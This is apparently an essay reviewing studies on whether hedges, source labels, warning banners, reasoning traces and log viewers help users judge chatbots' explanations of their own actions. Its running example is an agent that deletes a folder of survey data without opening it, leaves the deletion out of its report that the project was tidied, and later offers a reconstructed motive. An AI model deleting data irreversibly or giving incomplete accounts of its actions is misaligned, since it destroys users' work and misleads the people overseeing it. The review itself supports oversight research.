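Some tools help people read an entire run instead of checking one explanation. *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* describes a tool by the programmer Simon Willison that turns saved Claude Code sessions into web pages, with a summary on an index page and the full details on the pages after it. One of his examples runs to 12 pages. A programmer investigating a serious fault could manage that, but few people would read it to find out why a chatbot had moved a file.

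Docent, a research tool that the non-profit lab Transluce released in 2025, uses language models to search and summarise large collections of agent transcripts. A developer could use it to find out how often agents delete folders without opening them. Its summaries may be inaccurate, as summaries of reasoning may be, but here the reader can check them against the original transcripts.

Claude Code has a feature called "You should know", which is off by default. Occasionally, a second run of the same model rereads the conversation and looks for something the user may have missed, such as a trade-off Claude made without mentioning it. In the folder case, it might point out that the agent never looked inside old-exports. The second run has no tools, so it can't open the folder, and anything it suggests about the agent's motive is a reconstruction. The main agent doesn't see the note unless the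 user passes it on, which usefully keeps the agent from later repeating the note as its own reason.

Side chats in the desktop app offer similar protection. They have access to the main conversation but add nothing to it. If the user asks "why did you delete it?" in a side chat, the answer stays out of the main record, so the agent won't later find its guess there and treat it as evidence.

AGDebugger, a prototype that Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, comes closer to testing a motive. It lets a developer return to an earlier message in a run by a team of agents, edit it, and run the agents again from there. A developer could use the same approach to rerun the folder task with a different folder name. Suppose the agent deletes a folder named old-exports in 18 of 20 runs but one named survey-data in only 3 of 20, and the search finds no references in any run. Then "because the search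 found no references" can't be the whole explanation, since the name also affects the decision. But the 40 runs show only the agent's general tendency, and the run that destroyed the survey data could have been an exception.

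## Experiments on how readers respond to hedged wording

A label on an explanation is useful only if it changes what the reader believes or does. The user with the missing folder might read "that I took it for leftover build output is my inference" and still act as if the agent had remembered its reason. They might then tell the agent that survey data isn't build output, consider the problem solved, and lose another folder next month because the agent tends to delete anything with "old" in its name.

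Users heed a label when they change what they believe or do in the right direction because of it. In the folder case, the user would treat the motive as a guess, still believe that the agent deleted the folder without opening it, and perhaps set up a backup. Users who notice the label or report lower trust haven't necessarily heeded it, since people can ignore a warning they noticed, or call a chatbot untrustworthy and still do what it recommends.

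A literature search found no experiment that attaches a source label to a chatbot's explanation of its own conduct, though one may exist. The closest studies test confidence hedges and standing notices on ordinary answers, such as replies to medical questions or advice about a quarrel. These studies provide indirect evidence about self-explanations, and some are much more useful than others.

### "I'm not sure, but"

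Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges like "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so participants could not use them to tell which answers were wrong.

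| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less and got more answers right. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Even the first-person group did no better than people who had no AI, but the AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, which made it a poor assistant.

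First-person hedges also led some people to look elsewhere for information. People in that group reported using their own web searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. These self-reports may be inaccurate. Across the groups with AI, participants said they had relied on the linked pages in 64% to 72% of cases, but they clicked a link in only 31% to 35%.

First-person hedges helped readers most, but they also lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, which developers may not like. Impersonal hedges had no such effect.

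How much readers rely on an answer also depends on the strength of the hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I would say it's", 64% with "I believe it's" and 100% with "I know it's". "I believe", which OpenAI's first Model Spec draft suggested, expresses uncertainty, but most readers will probably rely on the answer anyway.

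### Better beliefs without better decisions

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal confidence with the confidence its wording gave to readers. Across several experiments, 301 people read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers then measured how well those estimates separated right answers from wrong ones:

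discrimination = probability that a random right answer gets a higher estimate than a random wrong one

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while readers of the models' normal explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. So the probabilities contained useful information about the models' likely errors that readers didn't get from the explanations.

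The researchers next had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this using ratings they had already collected, and didn't test a chatbot with matched wording on new people.

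But the better beliefs didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people also had to choose an answer, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most lacked the expertise to improve on an answer they had good reason to doubt. Kim and colleagues' participants could check answers by searching the web, which probably helps explain why hedges improved their accuracy.

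Longer explanations also made readers more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. In the folder case, the source label lengthens the reply from 15 words to 39, which might raise the user's confidence while the meaning of the words lowers it.

A label could also include the reason the system is unsure. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people judged factual claims with the help of an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the uncertainty, such as a contradiction between sources, and another read an explanation of the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives results from what appears to be the same experiment. People rated the uncertainty explanations as more helpful than no explanation by half a standard deviation, a moderate difference, but their comments were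 mixed. Across the experiment, participants reported using the AI's explanations more when the system was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). This difference is in the desired direction, but it is small and based on self-reports.

### Do warnings lower reliance on everything?

A common objection to hedges is that they make people doubt right answers as much as wrong ones. If readers accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and a hedge lowers both figures to 60%, they accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The objection is especially serious for a label that appears on every self-explanation.

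Kim and colleagues' data partly support it. The table compares unhedged with hedged answers within each group.

| Hedge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge led readers to miss some right answers but avoid a larger number of wrong ones. Randomly placed hedges probably had this effect because they prompted people to check, and checking can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the hedges themselves don't.

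Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is right. If p is the share of its answers that are right, a first-person hedge on every answer changes the reader's accuracy, in percentage points, by

8.4 × (1 − p) − 3.0 × p

Hedging every answer makes readers less accurate overall if the chatbot is right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the break-even point is about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis that treats all mistakes as equally serious. Chatbots now answer many ordinary questions correctly far more than 74% of the time, so hedging all of those answers would probably do harm. Their explanations of their own motives may well be right less often, so the case for hedging those is much stronger.

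Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested the objection more directly. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers looked only at cases where the first answer differed from the advice, so accepting the advice meant changing one's mind.

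One group saw the same reminder at the end of all the advice, to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full context. For another group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. A third group got the argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows the results for the logic questions.

| Advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
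|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With the reminder | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

The objection fits highlighting fairly well, since people accepted less bad advice but also less good advice, although the drop in good advice accepted wasn't statistically significant. It doesn't fit the reminder, because people who saw it accepted much less bad advice and no less good advice. The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between the two, and the only one that kept people who followed bad advice from gaining as much confidence as people who followed good advice.

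The results were less encouraging on the jar task, where none of the three changes significantly improved the ratio. With the reminder, the share of people who almost completely adopted helpful advice fell from 47% to 39%, and the share who did so with unhelpful advice fell from 32% to 21%. So the reminder, which had made people more discriminating on the other task, mostly just made them more cautious on this one. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups on either task.

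The reminder is a standing notice, but it is more specific than "AI can make mistakes" because it names something the chatbot may lack, which makes it a little like a source label. I suspect the specific wording helped, but the experiment didn't compare it with a vaguer notice. People also saw the reminder only four times in about ten minutes.

### Banners that change opinions

A larger experiment shows why reported trust is a poor measure of whether people heed a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel in their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some people saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others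 saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships, a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, or no banner.

The two explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. The warnings didn't reliably change how far people believed they were in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends. The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

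The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from the explicit warnings. The data are compatible with the warnings making people up to about 0.2 standard deviations less sure that they were right, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The study also doesn't resolve the objection about good and bad advice, because every participant talked to a flattering chatbot.

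Hedges in the medical experiment may have worked better than the banner because they were about one answer rather than the chatbot in general. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a risk exists without thinking it applies to them. They also point out that flattery may work through feelings, such as the sense of being understood, which the warnings left unchanged. The second explanation is less relevant to a dry report about a deleted folder, but the first probably applies to any standing notice.

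*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) is a small exploratory study in which 52 people rated short texts about finance, health or AI. The study found no significant effect of placing a disclaimer above the text, below it or in bold. When asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, people gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 for texts with no disclaimer and 3.26 for texts with a banner at the top, so these ratings are not a reliable measure of its influence.

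One participant in the study said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and that this increased their confidence in the information. A source label such as "The log gives no reason" might have the same effect, because it sounds scrupulous and might lead readers to give more credit to the guess that follows.

### Seeing the same warning every day

Habituation means responding less to something because of repeated exposure. Todkar suggests that people now treat AI disclaimers as background text, but that study was a single short survey and didn't measure change over time. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect with long use, but their experiment was too brief to test this.

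Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, ran a longer study, in which 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser extension for two weeks. The extension sent each exchange to a second model, normally from a different company. If this model found a problem, a small marker appeared under the chatbot's reply. Clicking the marker opened a description of the problem, and the extension highlighted the relevant passage where it could. One type of problem was a chatbot falsely claiming abilities, access or completed actions. The extension would therefore flag an agent that said it had looked through a folder it never opened, if the second model could detect the false claim from the conversation.

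Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily change their behaviour visibly. One user reported writing less emotional prompts after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them. The weak effect on behaviour is disappointing because these flags were specific, selective and attached to the passage in question, which gave them most of the advantages a standing notice lacks.

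Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier research on security and privacy warnings in which repeated or vague warnings led people to pay less attention. The same would probably happen to a phrase like "based on the transcript" if it opened every self-explanation. However, most people ask a chatbot to explain itself much less often than they see the line at the bottom of the window, so the label might lose its effect more slowly. A label that varies with the record used, such as "going by the log" or "going by a summary", might last longer still. None of these studies measured how quickly any label loses its effect.

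### A hedge in a friendly voice

A label is part of a reply, and the reply's tone can also affect whether people believe it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and either a neutral or a warm chatbot to help answer them. The warm chatbot gave the same information but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a cheerful offer of more help. Each chatbot was wrong on three questions. People could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

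When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, but fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people accept more of what a chatbot says, right or wrong, which is the opposite of what an indiscriminate hedge does.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside sources. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

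The chatbots in this experiment didn't hedge, so it can't show how warmth and hedging interact. It does suggest two problems for labels. First, a label that encourages people to open the log may mainly reach those who would have opened it anyway, though the rise in web searches among Kim and colleagues' participants suggests that wording can persuade some others. Second, a reply such as "Great question! Going by the log, I got a bit carried away with the tidying" includes a source label, but its tone encourages the user to accept the stated motive. Developers who add labels should probably also make self-explanations less chatty.

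### Applying the results to "based on the transcript"

People respond to wording about the particular answer in front of them, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to chatbots' explanations of themselves. The evidence for general banners is weaker, since banners can change what people say about a chatbot without changing what people do. I therefore expect a source label inside an explanation to work better than a permanent notice under it. The effects of length and warmth probably carry over too, because neither depends on what the answer is about.

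The sizes of these effects don't carry over to labels that mark an explanation as a reconstruction, because "I'm not sure" is a plain warning, while "based on the transcript" could easily sound like a reason to believe the answer. A user may not realise that a transcript seldom records motives. The longer label in the folder case addresses this by adding that the log records no reason, but no experiment shows that readers understand the difference.

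The objection about right and wrong answers also takes a different form for self-explanations, because one reply can be right about the events and wrong about the motive. A good label should make the user doubt the motive but leave their belief in the events unchanged or stronger. Measuring overall agreement with the reply would not show whether the label did this. A label that made the user doubt that the agent had failed to open the folder would be harmful, even if it also made them doubt the motive.

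Users can check a chatbot's account of events against the log, which is better than a web search. Its account of the motive is harder to check, and there users are more like Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who had reason to doubt an answer but no good way to replace it. Users can still act sensibly without knowing the true motive. A backup, or a rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything, helps whether the agent was reacting to the folder's name or to the empty search.

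A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could show people the folder case with each of the four replies (unlabelled, hedged, source-labelled, or unlabelled above a standing notice), let them open the log, and ask how likely each claim is to be true and what they would do next. Someone who heeds the source label would be sure that the agent never opened the folder, unsure why the agent deleted it, and more likely to choose a safeguard than to correct the stated motive. Repeating the test with the same people over several weeks would show whether they still read the label.

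## Experiments on readers shown reasoning traces, summaries and sources

The proposed experiment with the four replies would let people open the agent's log. That may not be enough, because they would also have to find the relevant line and understand what it implies. Researchers have tested how well people do this with reasoning traces, summaries, sources and lists of an agent's actions. In most of these studies, people judged answers to questions such as physics problems rather than a chatbot's account of its own actions. The experiments with agents' logs come closer to testing self-explanation, but they are small.

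### Judging an answer with the reasoning beside it

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasoning helps people notice when a chatbot is wrong. They gave high-school graduates eight hard problems each in maths, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. For each problem, they saw an answer from DeepSeek-R1 and judged whether it was right, earning 25 cents for every correct judgement. R1 was right on four of the eight.

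Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a short summary of the trace by a different model, which is roughly what users of the big commercial chatbots get. The other two groups read arguments that another DeepSeek model, V3, had written afterwards. One read a case for the answer, and the other read cases for and against it.

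The results use four measures:

- precision = share of the answers people accepted that were right
- recall = share of the right answers that people accepted
- accuracy = share of all judgements that were correct
- false trust = share of the answers people accepted that were wrong, or 100 − precision

None of these is the rate at which people accepted wrong answers, but that rate follows from two of them. Because half of R1's answers were right, accuracy is the average of recall and the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. Rearranging gives

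wrong answers accepted = 100 − 2 × accuracy + recall

For the trace, that is 100 − 2 × 60.4 + 76.0, or 55.2%. The paper also reports the rate directly, and the two figures differ slightly, so the table gives both.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
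| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

### Are traces "persuasive but not informative"?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their results for traces don't support this. Acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 percentage points, while acceptance of wrong answers rose or fell slightly, depending on which figures one uses. If traces were merely persuasive, both rates should have risen by similar amounts. The phrase fits the one-sided argument a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by four or five points among people who read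 it, but their acceptance of right answers also rose by 14 points.

The paper's introduction goes further and says that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In the results, though, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these people didn't know enough to tell whether the answer was right. That is plausible, but it implies that the trace helped people judge the answer.

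The significance tests compare every other group with the one that read arguments on both sides, but the claim needs a comparison between the trace and the answer alone. A rough calculation from the reported rates, treating each judgement as independent, puts the rise in accepted right answers at 15 points, give or take 13, and the change in accepted wrong answers at zero, give or take 14. The benefit is therefore probably real, but the study is too small to rule out a sizeable rise in accepted wrong answers as well.

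Two of the tests on people's judgements gave statistically significant results. Reading the one-sided argument rather than both sides raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer by 73%. People who saw only the answer were also less accurate than people who read both sides. This second result looks fragile, because the paper's simpler comparison of the same two groups gives a gap of 7.3 points with a 95% interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0).

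Another weakness of showing both sides is that, compared with the trace, it made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who read both arguments accepted wrong answers and right answers less often than people who read the trace, by 8.3 points in each case, and the two groups were equally accurate. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the trace is the better choice when the AI is right more than half the time, and the two-sided argument is better when it is right less often.

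That condition could favour showing a rival explanation beside a chatbot's account of its motives, if such accounts are right less than half the time. In the folder case, a user who read both explanations would probably be slower to believe either, which is appropriate when the log isn't enough to tell which is right.

False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of its answers that are right, r the rate at which people accept right answers and w the rate at which they accept wrong ones, then

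false trust = (1 − p) × w / ((1 − p) × w + p × r)

The rates reported directly for the trace give an r of 0.75 and a w of 0.54. With p at 0.5, as in the experiment, false trust is 41.9%. If people kept accepting answers at the same rates, it would be about 7% for an AI that was right 90% of the time and about 63% for one that was right 30% of the time. Because false trust depends on how often the AI is right, a developer shouldn't quote 41.9% as a property of reasoning traces.

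The researchers also asked people beforehand whether they could solve each problem. A user asking a chatbot about its motive is most like the people who said they couldn't, because the user has no independent way to work out the answer. Those people judged correctly 46.7% of the time with the answer alone, 57.0% with the summary and 58.9% with the trace. Among people who thought they might solve the problem given time, accuracy was much lower with the summary (51.8%) than with the trace (61.7%). The paper gives no significance tests for these subgroups, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

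### The account people found most helpful

After each problem, people who had seen more than the AI's answer said whether the extra material helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces, 64.0% of the summaries, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments.

People found the one-sided argument the most helpful account of how R1 had solved the problem, which is close to the reverse of what one would expect. R1 wrote the trace before it answered, but V3 wrote the argument afterwards, from only the question and R1's answer. The argument is therefore a reconstruction by a model that took no part in solving the problem. This may be the study's most useful result for anyone designing self-explanations, because it suggests that readers judge such an account by how well it reads. By that standard, they would rate a chatbot's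 fluent "I deleted it because it was leftover build output" highly.

However, this result may have an innocent explanation. R1's traces are long and return to earlier steps, and the argument appeared under the words "This answer may be correct because". Some people were probably rating how clearly the text explained the chemistry, regardless of what the question asked.

Finding a trace helpful didn't make people better at judging answers either. When they found it helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Some traces may have been unhelpful because R1's reasoning was confused, and a tidy summary could hide that sign that the answer might be wrong.

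### Which sentences influenced the model?

Users who read a trace to find out why an agent did something have to identify which lines influenced the action, which is harder than judging an answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found that people are very bad at this.

Levy and colleagues collected traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple school maths problems. They chose a target sentence in a trace, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again with everything else unchanged. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the target. They switched off the randomness in the model's word choice so that only the deletion could cause a change.

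They then turned the results into a test. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced it, and included a hint showing how the target would begin without that sentence. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. They got 29.0% right, when guessing would give 25%, and the best score was 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, nor did a scientific background or frequent use of AI. On half of the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

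In one example, about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because the model's reasoning went in a different direction without it. Most readers would probably pick the sentence that restates the figures instead.

The example also shows a limit of the method. Deleting the restatement removed no information, because "60 m" was still in the problem. When a fact appears twice, removing either copy may change nothing, even though the fact is essential. The test also measures changes to one later sentence, and the model might have reached the same final answer through different steps. Some guesses scored as wrong may therefore have been sensible judgements about which information the model needed.

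This objection doesn't fully explain why people scored 37.8% on R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Something in Qwen's traces apparently drew readers towards the wrong sentences. Levy and colleagues could study only models whose traces are public, so it is unclear how well people would do with traces from Claude or GPT-6.

In the deleted-folder example, this result means that even a careful user could pick the wrong line of a surviving trace as the reason for the deletion. The label "my earlier reasoning described the folder as build output" would be true, but it would encourage that mistake if the line had no effect on the decision to delete.

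### Finding a mistake and noticing a gap

People do much better when the trace contains a definite error and they know to look for one. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single mistake, such as a wrong sum, in some of the traces. Fifty people recruited through university classes tried to find it.

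With a plain step-by-step trace, people picked the right step 95.5% of the time and reported a non-existent mistake in 7.7% of the sound traces. They did much worse with the most popular format, in which the model set out a plan before carrying it out, finding the mistake 57.1% of the time and raising false alarms on 19.2% of sound traces. Another format, which divided the problem into smaller ones, got the most votes for helping people locate errors but had the highest false-alarm rate, at 20.8%.

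Each person judged each format only once in this task, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgements. The ranking of the formats may not be stable, but the gap between what people liked and what helped them is large enough to take seriously. A company that chose its log display by asking users which they preferred could easily choose one that helps them less.

Omissions are harder to spot than arithmetic errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had added a contradiction, invented a detail or removed an important step.

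| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 2.22 |

The 39.4% figure overstates how well readers spotted errors, because 15.5% of people reported an error when there was none. Leaving out a step also reduced trust in the system much less than the other errors did. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in reasoning that models had written without interference.

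Moral questions are a difficult test because readers can disagree about the verdict itself. In this study, people who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system and report fewer errors. Still, omission is the kind of error that matters most in self-explanations. Traces often omit a hint that changed the answer, and the agent's report that the project was tidy left out the deletion. If readers are poor at noticing gaps, a list of important log entries missing from the agent's account would show them omissions they can't easily find themselves.

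Confident phrases like "it is evident that" cut the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but did not change their agreement or trust.

### Answers with sources

Sources may have a better effect than explanations because they give people something to check. Some of the evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. According to the summary in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

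Palod and colleagues report that inconsistencies in what the chatbot wrote also reduced reliance on wrong answers. Users can sometimes notice these without opening a log. If an agent writes "I deleted the folder without opening it, because it contained only build output", an attentive reader will wonder how it knew what was inside.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) came closer to testing a source label, although on ordinary answers. Crowd workers compared a good answer with a weaker one and said which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair again with accurate notes about the quality of each answer. In one version, the good answer came with a list of supporting passages, and the weaker one had a notice beginning "The response has no traceable origin". Other versions linked each statement to a passage or named topics that the weaker answer had missed.

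Across all versions, workers favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. This large change suggests that people can take in a plain statement about where an answer came from, but there are good reasons to expect less from a label on a self-explanation. The critical notes appeared only on the weaker answer, beside a better one, whereas a user asking about a folder gets a single account. Workers also judged each pair twice in a row, which made the researchers' interest fairly obvious. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

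In their comments, the workers wanted sources for factual questions but often dismissed them for questions of opinion. One wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". A user might treat questions about a chatbot's motives the same way, assuming that the chatbot knows them and needs no evidence. The label would then have to correct that assumption before it could help.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail, which is closer to the interface that links an agent's claims to its log. PaperTrail splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims, matches them with claims and evidence in scientific papers, and shows which claims have no support and which relevant findings the answer left out. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used it to edit a model's draft about four papers on Mars missions. They also did a similar task with ordinary citations, which showed the source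 passage when clicked.

PaperTrail lowered their trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. That is 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect (p = 0.015). To measure reliance, the researchers looked at how much of the draft people kept:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / number of words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means that someone did not change the draft. The average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, not a significant difference (p = 0.313). Participants had become more suspicious of the model but kept about as much of its text. The warning banners about flattery had a similar result, lowering trust without reliably changing what people intended to do.

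The link between trust and reliance also disappeared. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more kept more of its draft (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06. Time pressure may be one reason. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. More than half of the participants mentioned the time pressure, and one said it had made them depend on the AI more. People also found PaperTrail harder to use than ordinary citations.

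The reliance score has an important weakness, because it counts edits whether or not they improved the draft. Someone who checked every claim, found the draft accurate and changed nothing would score 1, the same as someone who checked nothing. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons such as rushing through without using the features. Excluding them should, if anything, have made an effect on behaviour easier to find.

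Checking is much easier in the folder case, where there is a five-entry log to read instead of long papers. Linking claims to the log might therefore change behaviour more than PaperTrail did, at least in short sessions.

### Reading an agent's log

Several experiments have asked people to work out what an agent did. None appears to have shown people the agent's own explanation alongside its log and counted how often they caught a false explanation, so the experiments test only part of what a user with a missing folder has to do.

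Three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) used an agent that operates a computer. The existing display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, and people using it missed small errors that had a large impact. The researchers tried three alternatives and then tested a new interface designed for finding errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which credits the work to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports that the new interface improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. A better log display may therefore not be enough, since users who feel sure they have checked the log will probably stop looking.

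*AgentGUI* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Eight people answered questions about long agent runs, such as which files the agent had produced, which commands it had run and how it had spent its time. They got 93% right with the new interface and 80% with an existing viewer (p = 0.031). Most of the questions were about what happened, for which a log is the right source. The researchers had also told people what to look for, whereas the owner of the survey data had no such prompt.

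In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent, and nobody told them what question to ask. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no outward sign. People were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The deleted folder is also a silent defect, because the project looks fine without it. Its log is easy to misread too, because "no matches" for old-exports looks like proof that nobody needed the folder, when it shows only that no code mentioned it.

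Instead of reading the log, users could question the chatbot. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people make simulated factory decisions with a chatbot and with a dashboard, which displays the important data on one screen. The chatbot could make information easier to get, while the dashboard remained useful for overview and verification. This is a reasonable argument for offering both, although the study was exploratory and 18 of the 20 participants had studied computer science. Verification is more necessary when a chatbot answers questions about its own conduct, because users are then relying on the system they are trying to check.

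Some researchers doubt that reviewing a log afterwards is the right approach. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, an agent that works in steps that the user can inspect and change along the way. In a test with 16 people, taking part in the work affected both the results and how well people understood the task. The researchers conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as they are made, rather than better review afterwards. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it compared PISTA with a baseline agent and not with an improved log. But the argument is strong for irreversible actions. Even a better log couldn't bring back the deleted survey data, but a pause before the deletion would have given its owner a chance to object.

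Even then, the user has to recognise the danger. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also describes an experiment on agents that operate computers. It found that the choice of oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. A user might well quickly approve "Delete old-exports (no references found)", but "Delete old-exports, which I have not opened" would give them a better reason to stop.

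## What users do in real conversations and after agent failures

In most of those experiments, researchers planted a problem to see who would notice it. People using a chatbot for their own purposes get no such cue. A study of nearly half a million real exchanges gives a rough idea of how often they question chatbots' answers, but the study doesn't separate self-explanations from other answers.

### How often people question an answer

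In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message. The 489,283 pairs come from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from users who opted in. A language model classified a user's message as checking if it asked for evidence or just "Are you sure?", as challenging if it disputed or corrected the answer, and as accepting if the user carried on without doing either. The researchers set aside about a quarter of the pairs, mostly because the answer made no checkable claim or the user didn't respond to it.

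In the remaining 368,644 pairs, users checked or challenged the answer an estimated 28.7% of the time. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of those for checking, 92% for challenging and 81% for accepting, but nobody measured how many checks the model had missed.

Biswas and Lin then looked at which features of an answer went with scrutiny. For checking, they estimated

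ratio = (checks per acceptance with the feature) / (checks per acceptance without it)

after adjusting for things like the topic, the length of the answer and the chatbot. If people normally made 10 checks for every 100 acceptances, a ratio of 1.10 would mean 11.

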